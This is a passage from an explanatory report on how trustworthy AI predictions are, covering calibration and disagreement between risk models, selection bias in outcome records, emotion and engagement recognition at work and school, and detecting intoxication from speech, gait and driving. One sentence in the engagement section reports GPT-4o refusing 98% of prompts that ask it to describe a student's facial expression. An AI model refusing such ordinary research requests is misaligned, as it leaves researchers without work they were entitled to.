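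More data removes only some of this disagreement. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models to estimate whether an ovarian tumour was malignant and applied them all to the same 100 patients. When the models differed only in which patients were in the training sample, the range containing 95% of the estimates for a patient averaged 22 percentage points with 400 training cases and 4 points with 10,000. When they also varied the statistical method, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital that supplied the data, the range was still 39 points with 10,000 cases. For one patient it was 99 points. On average, 11% of the models put a patient's risk on the opposite side of the usual threshold for action from the majority.

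The larger training sets were synthetic, and some of the models came from hospitals in other countries, so part of the spread reflects real differences between populations. Those differences still matter to a manager who buys software developed in another country. Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model can still improve decisions across a whole population, even though its estimate for any one patient remains highly uncertain.

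Poor calibration explains some disagreements between models. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, built five models from the same six facts about 6,087 patients with suspected blood clots in the leg. The models discriminated about equally well, but their estimates for one patient ranged from 3% to 37%. The 3% came from a poorly calibrated model, and the two best-calibrated models gave 36% and 37%. A calibration test would have identified the poorly calibrated model, but it would not have removed every conflict. Three models with equal discrimination gave another patient 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.8%, on either side of the 2% threshold used for diagnosis. *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk* describes the same pattern in predictions of covid-19 deaths in Brazil.

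### Making two models agree

The owners of two conflicting models need not simply agree to differ. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, give a procedure that uses the conflict to improve the models:

1. Find everyone to whom the models give clearly different probabilities, say more than 10 points apart.
2. Split these people into those for whom the first model is higher and those for whom the second is.
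3. Count how many people in each group really have the condition. In any large group, at least one of the models must be wrong on average.
4. Take the largest error, allowing for the size of the group, and shift that model's probabilities for the group by the amount of the error.
5. Repeat until only a small share of people still get clearly different probabilities.

Suppose model A gives all 1,000 callers a 20% chance of being intoxicated, while model B gives 2% to the 100 with a speech disorder and 22% to the rest. The models are 18 points apart on those 100 callers. Only two of the 100 are intoxicated, so the procedure lowers A's figure for the whole group to 2%. Each correction lowers the corrected model's Brier score by the group's share of the population times the square of the shift, here 0.1 × 0.18², or about 0.003. The models are now at most two points apart for any caller, so the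 procedure stops.

Because every round improves a score that cannot fall below zero, the process must end. If α is the share of people on whom the models may still differ by more than ε, it takes at most

16 × (B₁ + B₂) ÷ (αε²)

rounds, where B₁ and B₂ are the starting Brier scores. With ε at 10 points and α at 5%, the limit for these two models is about 10,000 rounds, and they needed one. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran the first tests on real data. On five standard datasets, including ones on criminal reoffending and credit, the procedure converged quickly and left the models almost identical. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) extends the idea to many models at once, starting with the pairs that disagree most.

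This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that conflicting models make individual probabilities arbitrary, but it guarantees only agreement, and the agreed probabilities may still be wrong. Roth and colleagues compare a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God chose the rainy half of the days at random before time began. No one could tell the two worlds apart from a record of the weather, so two forecasters could agree on 50% in either, even though in the second it was already settled whether each day would be rainy.

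They also consider Kasey, one of the 1% of people on whom the reconciled models still disagree. They argue that because there are few such people, an institution can refer them to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours them. That policy is sensible, but it requires the institution to run a second model.

The procedure also requires both sides to accept the same record of outcomes, and their agreement means little if that record consists of managers' guesses.

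### Choosing where calibration is promised

Höltgen instead denies that the reference class problem is a real problem. On his view, every probability comes from a prediction method that turns some facts about a situation into a number and ignores the rest, and there is no true probability that this number could fail to match. He judges predictions by whether they are calibrated on the sets of cases someone cares about, meaning that the probabilities in each set add up to the number of events that occur.

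The decision determines the sets of cases on which the forecasts have to be calibrated. In his example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 and being caught in the rain without one is a loss of 3, so it is better to carry one whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. Predicting the total loss from that policy only requires the forecasts to be calibrated on two sets of days, those with a forecast above 25% and those with a forecast below it.

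This is a practical way to state what software must achieve, but it leaves open who chooses the sets. An employer that wants to predict its own costs might be content with calibration across all staff, but a worker with a speech disorder, who would be harmed by a false accusation, has good reason to want calibration guaranteed for people like her. Höltgen also concedes that calibration is too much to hope for on a set as small as the few grave decisions one person may face. Maria is in that position if she could lose her job over a single call.

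He also shows that past calibration is good evidence of future calibration when the tested cases resemble a random sample. If a program's probabilities are 20 points too high on average across a population, fewer than 0.4% of random samples of 500 cases would show an average error of less than five points. Tests of explanations for people's behaviour rarely use random samples.

### Checking mostly the people already suspected

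In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 callers who received a figure of 20% were intoxicated. Suppose the employer breath-tests only the callers a supervisor suspects, and supervisors suspect 60% of the intoxicated callers and 5% of the sober ones.

| | Intoxicated | Sober | Share intoxicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| Not tested | 80 | 760 | 9.5% |
| Everyone | 200 | 800 | 20% |

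The 20% figure is correct, but in the employer's records 75% of the people given that figure were intoxicated. A developer who trusted those records would raise the figure to 75%, which would pass every available test but be almost four times too high.

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, produced this effect in simulations with a perfectly calibrated model. The model's probabilities looked too low when people with the condition were twice as likely as others to have a recorded outcome, and too high when they were half as likely. The measured calibration was correct when the chance of having a recorded outcome depended only on facts that the model also used.

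That last result depends on the simulated model having the right probability for every combination of facts, which the program that gives everyone 20% does not have. If the employer tested all 100 callers with a speech disorder and a random 100 of the others, it would expect 2 + 22 = 24 of the 200 to be intoxicated. That is 12%, so the 20% figure would look too high.

The standard correction weights each tested person by one divided by their chance of being tested. Here 120 ÷ 0.6 = 200 and 40 ÷ 0.05 = 800, which restores the true figures. But the employer cannot work out that supervisors catch 60% of intoxicated callers without knowing how many they miss. Corbin and colleagues therefore recommend adding randomness to the system. They simulated hospital software that advises doctors to skip blood tests whose results are predictable, and had it withhold some of this advice at random so that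 some of those tests were still done. With the random cases suitably weighted, the estimates matched the model's true performance.

An employer could likewise breath-test a random selection of the callers given a 20% probability. Four hundred tests would estimate the true share to within about four percentage points. Testing only volunteers would bias the estimate, since people who had been drinking would be more likely to decline. But randomly testing people who aren't under suspicion is intrusive, so collecting good evidence of calibration burdens staff as well as the company.

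A high accuracy rate can reflect how the cases were selected rather than the skill of whoever judged them. Kane (2013), in *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, examined the research that US prosecutors cite in support of officers trained to recognise drug use. In one field study, blood tests found drugs in 94% of the suspects whom the officers judged to be on drugs. But colleagues had already arrested all 173 suspects, and a second screening had removed anyone without visible signs of drug impairment. The officers then judged every remaining suspect to be on drugs. Kane points out that if they had tossed a coin to decide which suspects were on drugs, about 94% of the suspects it picked would also have had drugs in their blood.

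The blood tests could not show what caused the bad driving either. More than half of the suspects had also been drinking, and about a quarter of those who tested positive for marijuana had only tiny amounts in their blood.

The same bias occurs wherever a decision determines whose outcome becomes known. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have fled. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses this example to explain the problem, which researchers call selective labels. In medicine it is usually called verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer, where only men with a high blood marker are advised to have a biopsy, and finds that statistical corrections work poorly when a study contains few missed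 cases. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of thyroid diagnosis, found that verification bias was the most frequent source of bias in the studies it covered, because laboratories generally confirm the diagnosis only for lumps that surgeons remove.

Some causes, such as disengagement, have no definitive test. One honest approach is to report two sets of results. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions mean that doctors never observe the relevant outcome for some patients. It uses ordinary accuracy measures where the outcome is known and compares the model with experts' guesses where it is not. Workplace software could likewise be checked against breath tests and managers' opinions separately.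 Combining the results is risky if only flagged workers are tested and managers' opinions are used for everyone else. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that using different standards for different people can bias results in either direction.

### What a calibration claim has to state

"Our probabilities are calibrated" is too vague to test. A company could defend something like this invented statement:

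> Between March and June 2026, our software gave alcohol a probability of about 20% on 4,000 calls by staff at two call centres in Ireland. We breath-tested a random 400 of these callers straight after their calls, and 84 (21%) were over the drink-drive limit. Of the 40 who had told us about a speech disorder, three (7.5%) were over it. We have not tested whether alcohol caused anyone's slurred speech.

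It names the population tested, so a buyer in another country or industry can see that the test did not cover its own staff. It also explains how the company chose the people to test. Without that explanation, the 21% could be as misleading as the 75% in the example above.

The outcome is judged by a breath reading, and the last sentence is there so that readers don't mistake the figure for the probability that drinking caused the slurring.

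Results for a group should be reported with the number of people they are based on. Three people out of 40 is compatible with a true share of about 2% to 20%, so the company cannot yet promise that its probabilities are calibrated for callers with a speech disorder, though it has good reason to suspect that 20% is too high for them.

The dates matter because staff, microphones, drinking habits and software all change. If the company installed a new version of the software in July, these results are for a program its customers no longer use.

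## Do faces, voices and screen activity show what a person feels or whether they are engaged?

Faces, voices and screen activity are weak evidence of what a person feels at a given moment or how closely they are paying attention. Software meant to detect these states is also harder to test than an alcohol detector, because anger and boredom have no equivalent of a breath test. For emotions, the "ground truth" that researchers check software against is usually the opinion of people who watched the same recording. A program can closely match those opinions and still be wrong about the person.

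### How emotion recognition works

Emotion recognition software turns a signal, such as a video, into features, then uses labelled examples to learn which features go with which emotion. A system described by Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, shows the steps:

1. The software finds the face in each frame of a video, at six frames a second.
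2. It reduces each face to 1,024 numbers that describe its appearance.
3. It learns from 247,292 YouTube clips of faces, for which English speakers in India had picked emotion words.
4. For a new clip, it predicts what share of such raters would pick each of 30 labels.

If this program gives a face 60% for anger, it predicts that 60% of raters would call the face angry, which is different from a 60% chance that the person is angry. Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, argues more generally that an employer receives an attribution rather than a mental state, even if the output is called "engagement".

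Some developers get their labels by telling actors which emotion to portray. The labels then don't depend on an onlooker's guess, but Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) point out in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* that acted expressions are usually exaggerated. Actors also vary in how they express the same emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency.

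Other systems use facial muscle movements as their features, such as a lowered brow or a raised lip corner. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that such software agreed with expert human coders more than 90% of the time on posed, well-lit photographs taken from the front. In a 2017 contest with less controlled images, agreement fell below 83%. Software has probably improved since then, but even a perfect record of someone's muscle movements would not be enough to tell what they felt.

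### How often an emotion shows on the face

Many commercial products rely on the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory of basic emotions, according to The Atlantic's *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance*. The theory holds that everyone experiences the same six core emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Researchers in this tradition expect each emotion to have a typical expression, such as a scowl for anger, but they allow for variation, for instance when people hide their feelings to be polite.

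A scowl can reveal anger only if people usually scowl when they are angry and seldom scowl when they aren't. The first condition is sensitivity and the second is specificity, the same measures used earlier for the alcohol detector. Barrett and colleagues, whose review is the best-known challenge to the theory, call sensitivity "reliability". They drew on a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, covering 4,487 participants. On average, the expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% for individual emotions. By the criteria they adopted, 20 to 40% is weak evidence and 70 to 90% is strong.

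One field study in their review looked at 55 judo fighters who had just won a match. Only eight gave the smile that supposedly marks real happiness, with raised cheeks and wrinkles at the corners of the eyes, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time.

Barrett and colleagues could give no overall figure for specificity, because most studies don't report how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion. Suppose, as an invented example, that an employee is angry in 20 of 1,000 moments in meetings and scowls in 35% of those 20, the top of the range, which makes seven angry scowls. If she also scowls in 5% of the other 980 moments, because she is concentrating or the sun is in her eyes, that adds 49 scowls, and one in eight of her scowls is angry. If she scowls in only 0.5% of them, that adds about five, and seven in 12 are angry. A manager who doesn't know how often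 she scowls without being angry can't tell which figure is closer.

The ground truth in this research, meaning what participants actually felt, is uncertain. Most experiments relied on participants' reports, on observers' judgements, or on the experimenter's assumption that a given event would cause a particular emotion. People can be unaware of an emotion or unable to put it into words. Bodily measurements don't resolve this uncertainty, since the electrical conductance of an angry person's skin may rise, fall or stay the same.

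Durán and Fernández-Dols, two of the researchers behind the 22% figure, later published another meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). They estimated the average co-occurrence of an emotion and its full expression at 0.13, where 1 would mean that they always appear together. Including partial expressions raised it to 0.23. The correlation between the strength of the reported emotion and the strength of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

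Supporters of the theory replied in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) that the association the meta-analysis found is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology. They also argued that the meta-analysis had left out relevant studies, such as those on amusement, and that including them would have made the association larger.

The reply is good evidence that faces carry some information about emotion, which Barrett and colleagues don't deny. A correlation of 0.30 means that differences in one measurement account for about 9% of the variation in the other. A psychologist may reasonably call that a large effect, but it is far too small for a manager to read one employee's feelings from one expression.

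### Faces in large groups

A team led by Alan Cowen of the company Hume AI thinks that studies of six emotions and a few standard expressions miss most of what faces reveal. The team, which includes the psychologist Dacher Keltner, collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos of events such as births, funerals and practical jokes. The viewers chose from 34 emotions to describe how they felt, and these self-reports served as the ground truth.

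Cowen and colleagues tested how well a statistical model could predict viewers' average feelings about a video from one viewer's face. The correlation was 0.26 among American viewers and 0.14 among viewers in Japan. When they averaged the facial expressions of many viewers, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80. A film studio could therefore learn a good deal about whether a comedy is funny by recording a large audience, but a manager would learn much less about one employee by recording her.

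The model was predicting the average viewer's feelings, so even the 0.26 doesn't measure how well software can infer what the person on camera feels. The researchers say that accuracy for individuals is hard to establish because they don't know how consistently people report their own emotions. They also told viewers to use their faces expressively, after some people in pilot tests said they had suppressed their reactions. Employees in a meeting aren't told to do this and often have good reason to hide what they feel.

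They disagree with Barrett and colleagues about how emotions work but reach a similar conclusion about faces. Their findings do not support the idea that facial movements are "diagnostic of underlying emotional states", because individuals vary so much.

### What people feel and what others see

Training software on onlookers' opinions would do little harm if onlookers could see what people feel. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested this in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*. They trained models on podcast clips that outsiders had labelled, then tried them on monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings. They measured agreement between the models' predictions and the speakers' ratings on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

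One model, which analysed the sound of speakers' voices, scored 0.48 when it predicted how calm or excited onlookers thought the speakers were, but 0.03 when it predicted how calm or excited the speakers said they were. Another, which analysed the speakers' words to estimate how positive or negative their feelings were, scored 0.64 against onlookers' ratings and about 0.31 against the speakers' own.

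The human onlookers did no better. Their ratings didn't agree with the speakers' on excitement, and agreement on how positive the feeling was scored 0.30. This suggests the models weren't missing something people could easily hear. El-Tawil and colleagues also cite earlier research in which observers agreed with one another more than with the speaker. High agreement among annotators is therefore not good evidence that their labels are right.

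Agreement on how positive speakers felt rose to 0.6 to 0.8 when they talked about things that mattered to them personally. When the subject had little personal significance, agreement on the monologues fell almost to zero. Much of what people say on work calls is probably about such subjects. A language model scored how much each subject mattered to the speaker, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its scores for obvious errors.

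Newer models that interpret whole scenes are better at describing people as an onlooker would. Hong and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 on 36 videos of people making a bird feeder with a robot's help, using online annotators' descriptions of each person's emotions as the ground truth. Gemini's descriptions were closer in meaning to the annotators' (scoring 0.86) than the output of an older system that combined a face classifier with an object detector (0.77). The older system also tended to give negative labels where annotators saw someone neutral or content. Hong and colleagues note that a frown may mean concentration in tasks like this one, but standard classifiers often treat it as a sign of anger.

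When Gemini had to choose a single emotion word, its lead shrank to 0.808 against 0.799, a gap that could easily be chance. Its earlier lead came mainly from recognising objects and writing fuller descriptions. Taking the situation into account is a real improvement, since it can stop software from mistaking a craftsman for an angry man, but matching annotators more closely does not establish that the model correctly identifies what the person feels.

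Overall agreement can also hide large differences between emotions. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor*, a review of research on a tutoring program, compares face-reading software with what learners said they felt. The two agreed 75.6% of the time when the researchers grouped similar emotions together. Agreement was 84% for happiness and 7% for surprise.

### Signs of disengagement

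Software can also estimate engagement from behaviour that is easy to record, but each sign has several ordinary explanations.

| Sign | What a manager or teacher may conclude | What else it could be |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away | Daydreaming | Thinking, or reading a second screen |
| Slumped posture | Boredom | Back pain, or a low chair |
| Few keystrokes | Not working | Reading, or talking to a client |
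| Camera off | Doing something else | A slow connection, or a child in the room |
| Curt messages | Resentment | Haste, or writing in a second language |

Social workers at the US health company UnitedHealth got lower ratings for keyboard inactivity while they were talking to patients, according to a 2022 New York Times investigation described in The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*. The software may have counted every keystroke correctly, but the measure lacked construct validity, meaning it did not capture what it was said to measure, because much of a social worker's job is conversation.

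Even people struggle to judge the tone of written messages. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer-service conversations, compared the emotions writers reported with those outside annotators saw in their messages. Agreement averaged 0.21, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) notes that few researchers have systematically examined the limits of outsiders' labels, although the field relies on them and has begun to use language models as annotators too.

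Goyal, Shah and Rao (2026) tested whether five models that interpret images could recognise student engagement without being trained for the task (*Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition*). They used one still frame from each of 300 webcam clips of students, which annotators had rated on a four-level scale of engagement. The best model matched the annotators' rating 39% of the time, while always choosing the most common level would have scored 35.3%. On a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect, no model scored above about 0.10.

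GPT-4o, one of the five models, gave the same answer all three times for only 68% of images. When a prompt asked it to describe the student's facial expression, it refused 98% of the time. Its accuracy rose as a result, because the researchers counted each refusal as a vote for the most common engagement level. In the internal representations of another model, CLIP, images clustered by the student's identity and appearance rather than by engagement.

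These models are old, and a single frame cannot show changes over time. Systems trained for the task on the same dataset have reached about 60% accuracy. Newer general models may do as well or better, but a higher score would still only measure agreement with annotators.

Four of the five models did better on photographs of whole classrooms, and two of them scored about 0.60. The fifth gave every photograph the same rating. The researchers calculated the ground truth by counting a raised hand as 3, reading or writing as 2, leaning over the table as 1, and using a phone or bowing the head as 0, then averaging these scores across the class. The results show that some models can recognise what pupils are visibly doing. They don't show whether a model can tell if a pupil with a bowed head is bored or thinking, because a bowed head scores 0 either way. Models can also struggle to recognise the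 behaviour itself. In *Context Matters* (2026), a video model with no classroom examples to learn from identified 52.1% of actions in a small test, and had trouble with fine differences such as reading versus writing. It improved when the researchers gave it examples.

Some researchers check engagement labels. For *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025), ten experienced annotators rated 50 videos that already had them. The study also used a looser measure of accuracy, which also counts an answer as correct if it is one level away from the label. This is very lenient on a four-level scale, because someone who always chose the second level would be right about every video except those labelled as the fourth.

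### When looking away means concentration

Software can agree perfectly with annotators and still be poor at detecting attention. In a hypothetical maths lesson, for example, researchers film pupils at their laptops and cut the film into 1,000 clips. At the end of each clip, the pupil says what they were thinking about, and every answer is honest and correct.

| What the pupil was doing | Clips | Clips in which the pupil looked away |
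|---|---|---|
| Working out an answer in their head | 200 | 100 |
| Following the lesson on screen | 600 | 30 |
| Thinking about something else | 200 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 |

Annotators then rate the clips without hearing the pupils' answers. Their instructions list looking away as a sign of the lowest level of engagement. Such instructions are plausible, because Goyal and colleagues used "looking away, yawning" to define that level in one of their prompts, and say this mirrors how human annotators are usually trained. The annotators mark all 200 clips with averted eyes as disengaged. Software trained on their labels learns the rule and applies it perfectly, so its developer can advertise 100% accuracy.

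Of the 200 clips the program flags as inattentive, 130 show pupils who were paying attention, and in 100 of those the pupil was working out an answer. It also misses 130 clips in which pupils stared at the screen while thinking about something else. It classifies 740 clips correctly, fewer than the 800 that a program would get right by labelling every pupil attentive.

Asking some of the pupils would fix this, but more film of the same kind would not. Knowing what was on the screen would also help, since pupils who look away are more likely to be thinking if they have just seen a hard question.

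A school could compare camera scores with later test results, allowing for how well each pupil was doing beforehand. This might be a better test than anyone's opinion. An employer could compare scores with sales or resolved complaints, though a company that already measures its staff's output has less reason to measure their faces. Goyal and colleagues cite research linking disengagement to worse learning and higher dropout rates, but this does not show that a particular camera score predicts learning. In the invented lesson, the score might even fall as learning rises, if the pupils who try hardest look away most.

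### Who is most likely to be misread

Suppose one of the pupils is autistic and listens more easily when he isn't looking at anyone. He looks away in 60% of his clips, whether he is paying attention or not. For him, looking away is no evidence of inattention, but the software flags him in 60 of every 100 clips. If he is attentive 80% of the time, 48 of those 60 flags are wrong. A school should therefore ask for separate results for autistic pupils, and for pupils with attention disorders or impaired sight.

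Facial expressions are a particularly doubtful guide to the feelings of people born blind. Barrett and colleagues rate the evidence that people born blind spontaneously make the expected expressions as weak at best.

A system that works well in one culture can fail in another. When Cowen and colleagues trained a model on American faces and applied it to Japanese ones, its predictions had a correlation of 0.01 with average reported feelings, compared with 0.80 for a model trained in Japan. Japanese viewers had made similar but much smaller facial movements. After the researchers rescaled the intensity of expressions within each country, the American model's correlation rose to 0.67.

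That is good evidence that Americans and Japanese people share much of the meaning of their expressions. It also suggests that American software may misread people in Tokyo if a company installs it without adjusting it. The Japanese sample had only 61 people, and the study covered mainly rich countries. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a study of how people in northern Tanzania interpret faces, found little evidence that emotion perception is universal.

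Emotion recognition software can rate people differently by race within one country. The Atlantic reports that in 2018 the researcher Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through such software, which rated black players as angrier than their white teammates, sometimes even when the black players were smiling.

Disabled workers have begun to challenge such systems. The American Civil Liberties Union alleges that the screening company HireVue and its client Intuit denied a deaf employee a promotion, and that the rejection email advised her to "practice active listening". Both companies dispute the claims.

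### What employers use in 2026

Employers already use some of this technology, mostly on staff who talk to customers. According to Tech Brew, the insurer MetLife has for years used AI that monitors call-centre agents' energy, pace and tone, and shows a coffee cup on the screen of anyone who sounds tired. In 2026 Burger King began testing a headset assistant called Patty, which rates how friendly drive-through workers sound.

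Other products target offices. The Decoder reports that the furniture maker Framery has tested chairs that measure heart rate, breathing and nervousness, and that services from Aware and Microsoft can analyse the mood of internal messages. Imentiv sells emotional analysis of job candidates. When a journalist tried MorphCast's software in a meeting with her boss, it labelled her mostly "amused", "determined" and "interested", and occasionally "impatient". The EU bans most emotion recognition at work, and MorphCast has moved its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco area.

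Patents are a less certain guide to what may come next, because companies never sell most of what they patent. Microsoft has filed one for recording body language and expressions in meetings, and Amazon and Nvidia have filed others for detecting emotion from sound, according to The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026). In August 2026 a news site reported that Meta had patented a wearable device that analyses its wearer's emotions. An earlier prototype built for the office company WeWork gave high scores to uncomfortable smiles and never became a product. Ordinary workplace monitoring is much more common. The consulting firm Gartner estimates that nearly two-thirds of large US companies do it in some form.

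Burger King's headset has a better claim to validity than software that infers what a worker feels. If the company wants to know how friendly its staff sound to customers, customers' opinions are the right ground truth and the worker's mood is irrelevant. But customers may hear a foreign accent or a speech impediment as unfriendly, and software trained on their ratings would learn the same bias. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, gave a similar warning in the group's *How fast-food workers are being ranked and reprimanded with AI* (November 2026). She called scoring workers on warmth "sort of pseudoscience" that could penalise them for their accents or disabilities.

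## Can AI systems tell intoxication from illness?

AI systems can often detect changes in how a person talks, walks or drives after drinking, but there is little evidence that they can tell whether alcohol or illness is the cause. Most researchers use breath tests to compare drunk people with sober, healthy ones. A program can do well in this comparison by recognising slurred speech or an unsteady walk, both of which a stroke can also cause.

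### Speech

Speech is a weak guide to whether someone has been drinking. In *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside*, Greer, Fleig and colleagues (2026) recorded 18 licensed drivers reading short phrases before they drank and about 30 minutes afterwards, when their breath alcohol was at least 0.08%, the usual US limit for driving. They tested their models on each driver in turn, after training them on the other 17. The best model classified 61% of recordings correctly. Its AUC was 0.65, which means it had a 65% chance of scoring a randomly chosen drunk recording higher than a randomly chosen sober one, compared with 50% for guessing.

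Some drivers sounded clearly different after drinking, while others hardly changed. Every driver drank between the two recordings, so tiredness or familiarity with the phrases could also explain part of the difference. The drivers read the phrases aloud once beforehand to reduce the effect of familiarity. Greer and colleagues recommend using speech only alongside other signals, such as video.

A larger dataset gives similar results. *Audio-based Deep Learning Algorithm to Identify Alcohol Inebriation (ADLAIA)* (Bonela, He and colleagues, 2023) used 12,360 clips from 162 German speakers. Its model's sensitivity and specificity averaged 68% when identifying people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05% or more from 12 seconds of speech. The average rose to 76% for people above 0.12%, well over the US driving limit.

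In *Attention, sobriety checkpoint!* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2011), 79 listeners tried to tell from recordings whether speakers were drunk. Half of the recordings came from drunk speakers. The listeners averaged 55.8%, and the best scored 70%. The researchers' program scored 66.6%, which was above the listeners' average but below the best listener's score.

None of these figures is an error rate for sober people who have a speech disorder or haven't slept. Tiredness is another possible explanation because it also affects speech. According to *Survey on biomarkers in human vocalizations* (2024), researchers have detected sleepiness with reasonable accuracy from a single sustained vowel.

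### Walking

The results for walking are much stronger. Uche, Agu and colleagues (2025), in *DUI Detection From Gait Using a Multichannel 1DCNN-Attention-BiLSTM Framework*, analysed data from 121 people who drank under supervision and walked repeatedly along a 75-foot hospital corridor with a phone strapped to the waist. Measured against breath tests, the model identified intoxicated walking from about five seconds of movement with 92% sensitivity and 93% specificity. It was less reliable at alcohol levels below 0.03% and between 0.06% and 0.08%, just under the US limit.

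The model relied heavily on movement in one direction, and its accuracy fell by 15.8% without that data. Uche and colleagues connect this to balance, which US police also test when they ask drivers to walk heel to toe or stand on one leg. Someone with a balance disorder could therefore fail both the phone's test and the police test.

Uche and colleagues acknowledge that stress, injury and fatigue can alter a person's walk, and that they have not tested the model on people whose usual walk resembles a drunken one. They propose recording people after a treadmill run or in knee braces. They suggest acting only after three to five positive results in a row to reduce false alarms. This would help with a brief stumble, but a person with a limp may walk unevenly in every clip.

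Phones can also detect an altered walk that alcohol did not cause. In *Recognition of Gait Alterations Induced by Alcohol-Impairment Simulation Goggles* (Marciniak and Zubert, 2026), models recognised the walk of people wearing goggles that distort vision.

A better test would compare different causes of an altered walk. Li, Uche and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminating Between Marijuana and Alcohol Gait Impairments Using Tile CNN*, trained a model to tell whether a person had taken alcohol or marijuana, and it was right 94.6% of the time. This is good evidence that a person's walk can contain information about the cause of their impairment. But neither answer would be right for a sober person with multiple sclerosis. Researchers would need to include sober people with such illnesses in the same test.

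### Eyes and driving

Alcohol makes the eyes' quick jumps smaller and slower, lengthens the pauses between them, and affects steering and braking. In *Moving Beyond the Simulator*, Deuber, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether a car could use these signs to detect drunk driving. They had 54 people drive a real car on a closed track in Switzerland, with an infrared camera behind the steering wheel and a driving instructor in the passenger seat.

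All 54 participants first drove sober. Then 31 of them drank vodka and orange juice and drove twice more, once above 0.05% blood alcohol and once after their level had fallen below 0.035%. Another 12 drank plain orange juice without knowing that it contained no alcohol, and 11 drank nothing.

For drivers with blood alcohol above 0.05%, the system's sensitivity was 64%. It raised false alarms in 16% of samples from sober driving and 36% of those from driving at the lower alcohol level. The AUC was 0.75 for the camera alone, 0.72 for the driving data alone and 0.80 for both together. It stayed at 0.80 when the researchers added data from people who had drunk no alcohol to the training and testing. This makes it less likely that the system was merely detecting practice or tiredness as the day went on.

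The study does not show how the system would classify sick drivers. Deuber and colleagues excluded anyone who had a health condition that made drinking inadvisable or took medicines that interact with alcohol. This rightly protected volunteers, but it removed some of the people whom a car might mistake for drunk. The researchers expect worse results for drivers with eye problems. They also point out that older and novice drivers look around differently, and that the track tests included no other traffic, distractions or night driving.

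Similar data can also reveal low blood sugar. Deuber and colleagues analysed driving in 60-second stretches partly because such stretches had worked for detecting low blood sugar and drowsiness. In a test with 30 people with type 1 diabetes, software detected low blood sugar from driving, head movements and gaze with an AUC of 0.80, the same as for alcohol. Neither result shows whether a car could tell low blood sugar from intoxication. To find out, researchers would have to test one program on both drunk drivers and sober drivers with low blood sugar.

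### Measuring alcohol directly

Chemical sensors avoid much of this difficulty, because a stroke does not cause alcohol to appear in sweat. *Accuracy of Wearable Transdermal Alcohol Sensors*, a review of devices that measure alcohol through the skin, describes a test of an ankle monitor called SCRAM. The monitor's sensitivity for detecting whether people had drunk at least one beer was 98.6%, and its specificity was 95%.

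Results for a wrist device, WrisTAS, were much less consistent. Its sensitivity ranged from 24% to about 86% across studies. In the study with the lowest sensitivity, the device recorded data unreliably during 67% of drinking episodes.

Even a perfect sensor would measure alcohol rather than impairment. Greer and colleagues note that some people are visibly impaired below the legal limit while others show few signs at higher levels.

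### Illnesses that look like drunkenness

Several medical conditions can produce the signs that people and software associate with alcohol.

| Condition | What an onlooker may notice | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood sugar | Confusion, slurred speech, unsteadiness | A finger-prick glucose test |
| Stroke | Slurred speech, loss of balance, weakness on one side | An urgent examination and brain scan |
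| Head injury | Confusion, drowsiness, vomiting | An examination, and sometimes a scan |
| Multiple sclerosis | Slurred speech, unsteady walk, jerky eye movements | Medical history |
| Sedatives and some epilepsy medicines | Drowsiness, slurred speech, jerky eye movements | Prescriptions and a blood test |
| Exhaustion | Slow reactions, drooping eyelids | Recent hours of sleep and work |

A negative breath test is a good reason to look for a medical condition that resembles intoxication, but a positive test doesn't rule one out, since people who have been drinking also fall and hit their heads. Mistaking illness for drunkenness can be dangerous as well as insulting, because stroke and low blood sugar both need quick treatment.

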